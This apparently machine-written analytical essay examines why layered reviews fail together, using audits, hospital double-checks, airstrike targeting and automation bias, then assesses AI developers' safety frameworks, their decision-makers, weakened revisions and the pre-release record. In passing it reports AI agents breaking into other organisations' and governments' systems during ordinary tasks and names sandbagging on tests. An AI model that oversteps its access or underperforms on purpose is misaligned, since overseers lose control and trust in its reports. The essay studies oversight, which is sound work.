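The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment method rather than the repeat measurements. Re-measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than re-performing the audit of a multinational company. Still, the experiment is far stronger evidence than a comparison of scandals, because the researchers assigned plants to each system at random.

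The evidence on other remedies is less direct. European Union rules generally require listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, with extensions in some cases. Studies of mandatory rotation have had mixed results, perhaps because a new auditor has weaker ties to the managers but also knows less about the company.

Inspection has somewhat better support. Some countries long refused to let PCAOB inspectors examine local auditors of companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, and stricter warnings are not necessarily more accurate. But the finding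 suggests that auditors behave differently when someone may check their work, even if the client still pays them.

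## Why can several layers of review miss the same error?

The obvious remedy for a check that misses errors is to add another check. Suppose there are three checks, and each misses 10% of the errors that reach it. Then 10% of all errors get past the first check, 1% get past the second, and 0.1%, or one in a thousand, get past the third.

Reviewers often use the same database, report to the same boss and work under the same time pressure. An error that has fooled one reviewer may then be more likely than other errors to fool the next, and a third check may add very little. The argument for layered review assumes that the checks are independent.

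### The arithmetic of shared faults

Backup equipment has the same problem. A power plant may have three cooling pumps so that it can survive the loss of two, but a single flood can stop all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event disables several safeguards at once. In safety assessments of nuclear plants, such failures are the main reason duplicated systems are unavailable.

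The simplest way to allow for them is the beta-factor model, which the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. It splits each component's failures into a share β, which comes from causes that hit every component together, and a remainder that strikes each one separately. If n checks each miss a proportion p of errors, then:

P(all miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of errors (p = 10%), and 10% of those misses are shared by all three (β = 10%). The shared misses let through 1% of errors, and the separate misses let through 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%. In total, about 1.07% of errors get through, over ten times the 0.1% that would get through if the checks were independent.

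| Number of checks | Errors missed if checks are independent | If a tenth of misses are shared | If, in addition, 5% of cases skip review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 6.72% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 6.02% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 5.95% |

Extra checks can't reduce the shared 1%. Halving β to 5% would lower the combined failure rate of three checks to 0.59%, which no number of extra checks could achieve.

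The last column adds a coverage gap. If 5% of cases never enter the review and errors are equally common in both groups, more than 5% of errors get through, however many checks the other cases face. If the skipped cases were twice as error-prone, they would contain about 9.5% of all errors. TD Bank left 92% of its transactions outside automated monitoring, so better rules for the other 8% would still have left most transactions outside it.

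The value of β here is an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of it for most human reviews. The model is also crude, because it includes only faults that affect every check or just one. Risk assessors for US nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which also include faults shared by two of three components.

Checks can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some errors are harder for everyone to spot. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each reviewer misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer misses 19%. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but three reviewers together miss 0.34% instead of 0.1%. In the extreme case, every reviewer misses the same tenth of errors, and a hundred reviewers do no better than one. An organisation that has measured each check only on its own can't tell which of these situations it is in.

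Extra layers might even make things worse. After the attacks of September 11, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites, and the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three reasons: one fault can defeat all the guards, each guard may leave the work to the others, and people who feel better protected may take more risks. Its computer simulation of a simplified guard force supported two of them, including the shared fault. A simulation can show that such effects are possible under its assumptions, but not how often they occur among real guards.

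### Many reviewers, one source

Reviewers who use the same information tend to make the same mistake. The note that could have corrected the entry for the school in Minab was not in the targeting database, so another officer checking that database would have found the same wrong entry.

In the air war against ISIS, reviewers also relied on the same video. Aerial footage often does not show people indoors, under trees or beneath the tarpaulins that shade market stalls, according to Khan's reporting on the Pulitzer Prizes site. A second analyst watching the same feed can't see them either. The review after a strike relied on video too, so reviewers could easily miss a family buried under the house that had hidden them before the strike.

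Reviewers who share assumptions can miss the same error even when the footage is good. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, strike planners made two errors that reinforced each other. They tended to interpret ordinary objects and movements as hostile, and they paid little attention to predictable influences on civilians' movements, such as Ramadan, the midday heat and orders from ISIS. Someone who doesn't know that families may sleep through the day during Ramadan can take an empty yard as evidence that no family lives there, and a colleague with the same training can make the same mistake. Lawrence Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, said in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that the US military has a process for protecting civilians, but that "implicit assumptions" weaken it.

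Reviewers may also depend on the same commander or budget. TD Bank's flat budget limited both its monitoring rules and the tests that could have exposed the rules' weaknesses. Rank can also make one reviewer depend on another, and the second check adds nothing if the junior reviewer always gives way. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, reports that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a drug that a senior nurse has prepared.

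### Do two nurses catch more errors than one?

Medication double-checks are among the best places to study layered review, because researchers can watch both checkers and then find out whether the patient received the right dose. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. A double-check is primed when the second nurse gets a hint, such as being asked to confirm that a syringe contains five millilitres.

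In 2016 researchers shadowed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers, who had trained as nurses or pharmacists, recorded what the nurses gave and how they checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts.

Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Of these, 36 (1%) got one, 3,296 got a primed check, and 231 got an incomplete check or none. The hospital could therefore have reported 93.5% compliance by counting every completed double-check, or 1% by counting only the independent ones its policy required.

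Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. The count excludes errors of timing but includes any other departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so it doesn't mean that most of the children were in danger. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check as without (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21).

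That interval is wide because so few doses went without a full check. It includes a one-third reduction in the odds of an error, so the study did not prove primed checks useless. It also could not show whether independent checks work, because nurses did hardly any. But the checks seem expensive for such an unclear benefit. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each one, or about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital, which costs roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

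Results were better when checks were optional. Nurses could choose whether to double-check another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines, and they double-checked 416. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the others, and their adjusted odds of an error were 0.71 times as high (0.54 to 0.95). Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, so perhaps people pay more attention to a check they requested because they were unsure. But the nurses chose which doses to check, so other differences between the two groups of doses could explain the result.

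Experiments avoid that problem but have been small. In a randomised simulation with planted errors, seven of 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check found the errors, compared with two of 22 pairs told to single-check. Double-checking may well have helped, but two thirds of the pairs told to do it still missed the errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double-check could have stopped before the drug was given but did not. In 14, the nurses went over the faulty step together and failed to recognise the mistake. In the other 15, their check apparently didn't include that step.

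Zhao and colleagues conclude that there is still too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. A few years earlier, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, had responded to a similar verdict. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* agrees that good studies are lacking but defends independent checks when hospitals use them selectively. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since most of the disappointing results concern checks that were primed or that researchers did not clearly define.

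### Why checks lose their independence

Time pressure is one reason. The studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed attribute failures to double-check medicines properly to interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses also skip the check deliberately when the risk seems low or when they trust a colleague's accuracy. In Sydney, the odds that nurses would do a required check were 1.5 times as high at weekends as on weekdays. Time pressure also tends to affect every layer at once. An urgent strike, for example, leaves the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all short of time.

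Rules about paperwork can make checking worse. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, traces primed checking to a rule requiring two nurses' signatures. Primed checks were a practical way to get the second signature, and the researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole check for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is sensible only if somebody did check on Wednesday; otherwise, later nurses can repeat an error while the signatures for it accumulate. Adelaide's perfect checklist records may have come about in a similar way.

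A double-check can leave out most of its steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training exercise with planted hazards, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% of the time.

People may also put in less effort because somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner while doing other tasks. Those who expected only the team's results to be evaluated cross-checked less and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Even combining both partners' findings, the pairs did no better than one person.

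As a rough illustration, if one person working alone would catch 90% of failures and two partners would each catch 25% fewer, each partner would catch 67.5%. Even if they missed failures independently, together they would catch only 89.4%, slightly less than the one person alone. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance worked about as carefully as people working alone, and for them adding a second person did help.

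The order of the checks matters too. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. When the first inspector was almost always right, the second gradually checked less and missed more of the remaining defects than someone inspecting alone. Experience had given the second inspector good reason to trust the first, but the purpose of the second check is to catch the first inspector's rare mistakes.

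### Trusting the machine

The same thing can happen when the first inspector is a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. In the main experiment in *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected and marked the boards. The robot's marks were correct for the first three quarters of the task, but it then missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

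Both groups took their time and uncovered almost all of each board, so a supervisor checking a log of their mouse movements would have seen thorough inspections in both. The researchers suspect that the students working after the robot paid less attention to the boards, which such a log doesn't record.

The second check was still worth having. The robot missed five of 96 defects, and the students who checked after it reduced that to an average of 1.7. People working alone missed an average of only 0.8 of those five, so relying on the robot roughly doubled the number that got through. However, people working alone would have missed about 15 of the 96 if they had overlooked the other defects at the same rate. The participants were students with little at stake, and professional inspectors might do better. But professionals might also rely on the robot more, because they would have had months,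 rather than one session, to learn that it is usually right.

Software can also influence a review less visibly by filling in part of the answer beforehand, as it did on TD Bank's cash reports.

### Warnings that stop nothing

An error can also survive after a reviewer has found it, as it did when officers dismissed the aid official's objection to the Yabisat strike. In the beta-factor example, if nobody has to act on the third reviewer's findings, the organisation has only two working checks, and the share of errors that get through rises from 1.07% to 1.81%.

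A second reviewer can remove the first reviewer's doubt. In the randomised simulation of double-checking, some nurses voiced concern about the drug, but their partners wrongly reassured them or hurried them along.

The lessons of past errors can be lost in a similar way, so that the same faults remain for the next airstrike, whoever reviews it. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Defense University studied civilian deaths from US strikes. One of the researchers looked for patterns in the military's casualty files and later told The New York Times that the report left out almost all of those findings.

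### Can more review lead to more risk?

In Khan's series on the Pulitzer Prizes site, Lewis also argues that the military's precise weapons and its elaborate system for assessing their use may allow it to justify greater risks, legally and morally. Forces can now strike in city streets, but Lewis says they use the technology "so we can make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before", not to reduce the danger to civilians. Lewis's examples are missiles, so they support the claim about weapons better than the claim about review.

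The argument is at least arithmetically sound. Suppose 40 of every 100 strikes in a city would kill civilians if no one reviewed them, and review cuts this to 20. If commanders then feel able to approve 300 strikes instead of 100, the number that kill civilians rises from 40 to 60, even though each strike is less likely to do so. In this example, review reduces that number only if the total number of strikes less than doubles.

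Road safety researchers call this behaviour risk compensation, and have long debated whether it happens. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later research on seat belts mostly contradicts this. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that drivers compensated. But in an experiment in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers took more risks. The results may differ because drivers can feel what better brakes allow them to do, whereas a seat belt makes no difference until they crash.

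A targeting review seems closer to the brakes, because commanders learn from it exactly which strikes they may carry out. Lewis's argument is also stronger for commanders than for drivers, because the added danger falls on other people, so fear for their own safety does little to restrain commanders.

However, people don't always respond to extra safeguards by taking enough additional risk to cancel out the benefit. When hospitals in Norway introduced the surgical checklist, complications fell by more than a third, so any extra risks surgeons took were too small to offset the gain. ISIS had occupied cities, and without an elaborate review the coalition might still have fought there, perhaps with artillery that would have killed more civilians. The review plausibly led commanders to approve some strikes they would otherwise have refused, but there is no good evidence that it raised the total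 number of deaths. Testing whether it did would require records of the strikes commanders considered and rejected as the rules changed.

### What independence costs

The most direct way to make a check more independent is to give the reviewer different evidence. This can be easy, and Wirecard's auditors could have just asked the bank. But for a house in enemy-held territory, getting a second source may mean sending an informant into danger or waiting days for new images while the target moves.

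Hiding the first answer from the second reviewer takes fewer resources, but staff have to do it consistently. The Sydney hospital had a detailed policy requiring this, with a flow chart, and its nurses followed it 1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks only in higher-risk situations, and providing the staff and time to do them. If the Sydney hospital had required double-checks for a tenth as many doses, it would have freed about 120 nurse-hours a day, some of which could have been spent doing the remaining checks properly. A second nurse would no longer have checked the other doses, but based on evidence from the hospital's own wards, that might have made little difference. A cancer centre in Singapore dropped compulsory double-checks after they had become a "ritualistic chant". Reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four, but staff reports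 miss many errors, so this is weak evidence that the change was safe.

Using different kinds of checks can also help. Comparing the name on a vial with the name on a chart is a different mental task from recalculating a dose, and a barcode scanner could do the first while a nurse does the second. With automated output, a person could search before seeing the machine's marks. The students who saw the robot's marks still went over nearly the whole board, so hiding the marks might have added little time. Where people use the machine to avoid a full search, hiding the marks would eliminate most of the time saved.

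In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, feedback on individual performance restored the benefit of having a second person, but giving such feedback requires finding out which errors each reviewer missed. If managers can't do that and count completed checks instead, they may get more signatures without catching more errors.

Reviewers who have their own budget and can halt an action are harder for a manager to overrule, but they will sometimes be wrong. If three independent reviewers each wrongly halt 5% of sound actions, together they will halt about 14% of them. In a hospital, some of those delays would harm patients, and in a bank they would keep honest customers waiting for their money.

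## What safety gates do AI developers say they have?

At the leading AI developers, the company's own managers usually have the most power to hold back a new model. The companies describe how managers should make that decision in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. Twelve developers published a framework after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

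The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) follow the same outline. Staff test a model for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards. An internal group reviews those safeguards, someone decides whether to go ahead, and the company publishes part of its reasoning.

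### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage an important organisation, including Anthropic, for instance by tampering with the training of later models. The fourth covers automated research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

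The stated process centres on a document called a Risk Report:

1. **Assessment.** In-house experts assess the risks of the company's models and draft the report.
2. **Criticism.** Other staff look for gaps and weak methods. Anthropic will "usually" ask trusted outsiders too.
3. **Decision.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed.
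4. **Notification.** They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.
5. **Publication.** The company publishes a version with redactions every three to six months.

The board and the trust normally hear of a decision after the two officials have made it. But both must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the same danger anyway. An extra gate is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument tempting. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer.

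Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, so a model can come out between two of them. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. For a model used inside the company, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Staff may therefore have used the model for weeks before outsiders learn of the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review before internal deployment, but the policy itself doesn't specify one.

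Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time. In a November filing, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. But the company's safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. However, the external review rule applies to models that cross the threshold, so it is unclear whether the filing triggered it.

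### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The current version of OpenAI's safety framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached another AI company's systems, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it was still using the existing thresholds to classify a new model, Astra.

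The framework tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also lists "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing tests. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each ability it tracks. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI will not release a High model under the framework until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

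OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the group.

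OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only partly covers internal deployment. On its release, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new text's attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. On that reading, High cybersecurity ability probably triggers safeguards against such misbehaviour when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale, while High self-improvement ability triggers only security controls. The post also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI needed a response by 1 September 2026, because it had by then classed Astra as its first Critical model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate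 safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release, including alignment tests and close monitoring of models in internal use.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) quotes the company's April 2025 announcement, which set several conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Under another exception, given in a footnote, models that OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold, for example by further training, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

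### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model approaches or reaches one, its framework relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, if reviewers are willing to reject the argument.

That reviewer is hard to identify. Zhu compared successive versions and found that the three councils named in version 2.0 were later replaced by an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute also could not determine which internal body can halt a release independently of the executives. It credited the company with extending the framework to internal deployment, manipulation of people and models that pursue goals of their own. Version 3.0 also allowed the company to consider how much risk a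 model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released.

| | Who decides | Who can object | Internal deployment | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff, board and trust; the last two must approve some decisions | Covered, but publication can come after use begins | No general promise to delay if rivals do not |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group, by recommendation | Covered for some abilities and at the Critical level | Can lower requirements if a rival releases a risky system |
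| Google DeepMind | Unclear from outside | Unclear from outside | Covered in recent versions | Can consider competitors' risks (version 3.0) |

### Which promises could an outsider find false?

Some promises in the frameworks involve dates, so anyone can check whether the company kept them. Others are specific, but only someone with access to internal records could check them. Still others would be hard for the company to break, because it alone decides what they mean.

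| Promise | What would show that the company broke it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | More than six months without one |
| Anthropic will share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees | The internal distribution list, or enough staff who should be on it |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report | The approval record |
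| OpenAI will "publicly acknowledge" lowering safeguards because of a rival | Evidence of a lowered safeguard that OpenAI never announced |
| OpenAI's safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" severe risks | Probably nothing short of a disaster |
| Google DeepMind's safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Nothing |

Naming an approver makes a promise more specific, but the public still can't see who approved what. It mainly helps investigators afterwards, because they know whom to ask and which document should exist. OpenAI's promise to announce an exception is also weaker than it looks, because when there is no announcement, the public can't tell whether OpenAI has kept its safeguards or quietly lowered them.

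A dated promise can also be easy to check but unimportant. Anthropic could publish a report on time every six months, each concluding that its safeguards are adequate, and outsiders would know only that the reports exist. The company's separate safety roadmap has more substantive goals. One was to build an internal method for getting around its own safeguards on biological and chemical weapons that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026. The date and the comparison make this a much better promise than "strong red-teaming", although Anthropic judged the result itself. The policy calls roadmap goals public targets, not "hard commitments".

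Companies have some reason to be vague about which safeguards they will use, because nobody can list in advance every safeguard that an unfamiliar model will need, and a precise rule can turn out to be wrong. But a company could still commit to a result, such as the largest share of attacks that may get through in a test. AI Lab Watch complained that the sections on safeguards in OpenAI's framework generally set no such level of assurance.

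### How complete are the frameworks?

Two outside groups have graded the documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the AI risk organisation SaferAI scored twelve of them in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, with quotations and reasons, for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can dispute individual judgements.

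Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have improved a lot by adopting practices that other companies already used. The median company fell furthest short of the combined best practices in governance, where it scored 20% and they would have scored 75%.

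Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Plans for handling a model that escapes human control mostly described research still to be done. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal audit, the third line of defence at a bank. Only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive responsible for risk.

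The percentages measure what companies have written, so a developer with excellent but unwritten practices would score badly. Several of the same researchers had proposed the benchmark in an earlier paper, and another group might weight the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that AI risk management is young. Still, the missing items include a defined limit on risk and a clear statement of who has the power to call a halt, and it is hard to see how an outsider could check a safety gate without those.

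For the AI Safety Index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The others got a D or worse, with DeepSeek and Mistral each getting an F. The panel found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

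The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. A letter grade also gives less information than Stelling and colleagues' item-by-item scores. But the two groups used different methods, and both ranked the same company first and found its framework far from complete.

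### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise

Anthropic used to describe its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 2.2, the last with that approach, was not quite that strict, because it allowed Anthropic to take interim measures to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place at once.

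In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the approach with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more ambitious and include having "strong arguments" that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse the most capable models, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them on its own.

Anthropic's main reason for revising its policy is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked in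 the old policy and make the company's decisions more transparent.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then match their precautions. Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. Both depend on Anthropic's own view of what its competitors are doing in secret, so an outsider would struggle to show that a delay was due.

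The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Stelling and colleagues had already pointed out that if each company measures its risk against the others, standards can fall everywhere without any company appearing to have lowered them.

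Whether Anthropic was right depends partly on whether it would have kept its old promise under pressure. If it would have kept the promise even as a rival overtook it, the public has lost a real safety gate. Otherwise the public has lost little, and the new text is a more honest account of what the company would do. The timing somewhat supports the critics, because a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is hard, and Anthropic gave up the promise before facing the dilemma it cited.

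The policy still leaves the company free to pause whenever it thinks this necessary. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing down, with legal limits for the whole industry. A voluntary pause can protect people just as well as a promised one while it lasts. But except in the two competitor scenarios, the policy sets no conditions for starting or ending a pause, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether the company has resumed too early.

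### Changes that readers do not hear about

Many changes to the frameworks have received much less attention than Anthropic's. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could be retrieved, 43 in all, along with the companies' explanations of each revision. The study, published in September 2026, traced commitments from one version to the next across 12 revisions. It counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a promise covered, what triggered it, who had to act or how firmly it bound the company.

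The next test was whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of each change. Eight revisions had an explanation, and together they contained 392 material changes. Under the strict standard, a reader had to learn that the particular commitment, or a clearly identified group including it, had changed, and in which direction. The explanations fell short of this standard for 64% of the changes. Under a lenient standard, a mention of the general area was enough, and they still fell short for 30%. The other four revisions were all by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published no explanation for them.

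| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not identified (strict) | Not identified (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 58 | 27 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 3 |

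Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. The revisions also added 173 new commitments. Counting those as changes lowers the share to a little under half, so the frameworks have grown as well as loosened. On the strict standard, companies' explanations failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

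Some of the wording dropped between versions matters for later checks. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020 to 2024 rates. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. In version 2 it said only that it might do so, and its list of 12 changes didn't mention this.

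The counts are less certain than they look because Claude models did the first round of coding and all the repeat checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. Two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 items and often disagreed with the final codes on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in the final codes for the same sample. The broad finding still holds, but an independent human count would help. The study also can't show that anyone meant to hide anything, since people summarizing changes may just describe the parts they care about.

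### Why a changing text is hard to check

A reviewer checking whether a developer kept its commitments must first establish what they were on the day of the decision. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had changed a document but kept the same web address or version label. Two reviewers could therefore hold different documents with the same name and reach opposite conclusions about whether the developer kept its commitments.

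Revising a rule can also make what was once a breach count as compliance. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because short deadlines led to rushed and poorer tests. The company deserves credit for reporting so small a lapse, but under the new interval the same delay would not have broken any rule. The compliance rate depends on the definition, as it did with double-checks at the Sydney hospital, so a developer that can rewrite its definitions can improve its record without changing what its staff do.

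Developers still have strong reasons to revise their frameworks. The early versions contained guesses about models that did not yet exist, so a framework left unchanged for three years would be easy to check but probably obsolete. Anthropic found that fixed tests could miss new dangers or exaggerate old ones, and that detailed lists of safeguards were too rigid. It has reworded its automated-research threshold more than once since February 2026 and says the threshold is difficult to define. Some revisions also tighten the process, as when Anthropic gave its trust the power to request external reviews.

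Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to their policies and say whether it makes the policy stricter or looser. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but not of version 3.0, its largest. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been almost unreadable, which is a good reason to publish a list instead. The company plans another framework, on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the new framework replaces or overrides any part of the current policy, a list of those parts would let outsiders hold the company to each text for the period in which it applied.

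## What does the record show about those gates so far?

The safety gates in developers' frameworks mostly control the release of finished models to the public. Most of the harm recorded up to December 2026 happened before release, while companies were training and testing models in-house. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. Some got into the computer systems of governments and other companies, usually while trying to complete an ordinary assignment or a test.

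### Missing risk tiers at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a new California law. The law lets large developers write their own safety rules but requires them to follow those rules. In the framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model gets a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier has its own precautions.

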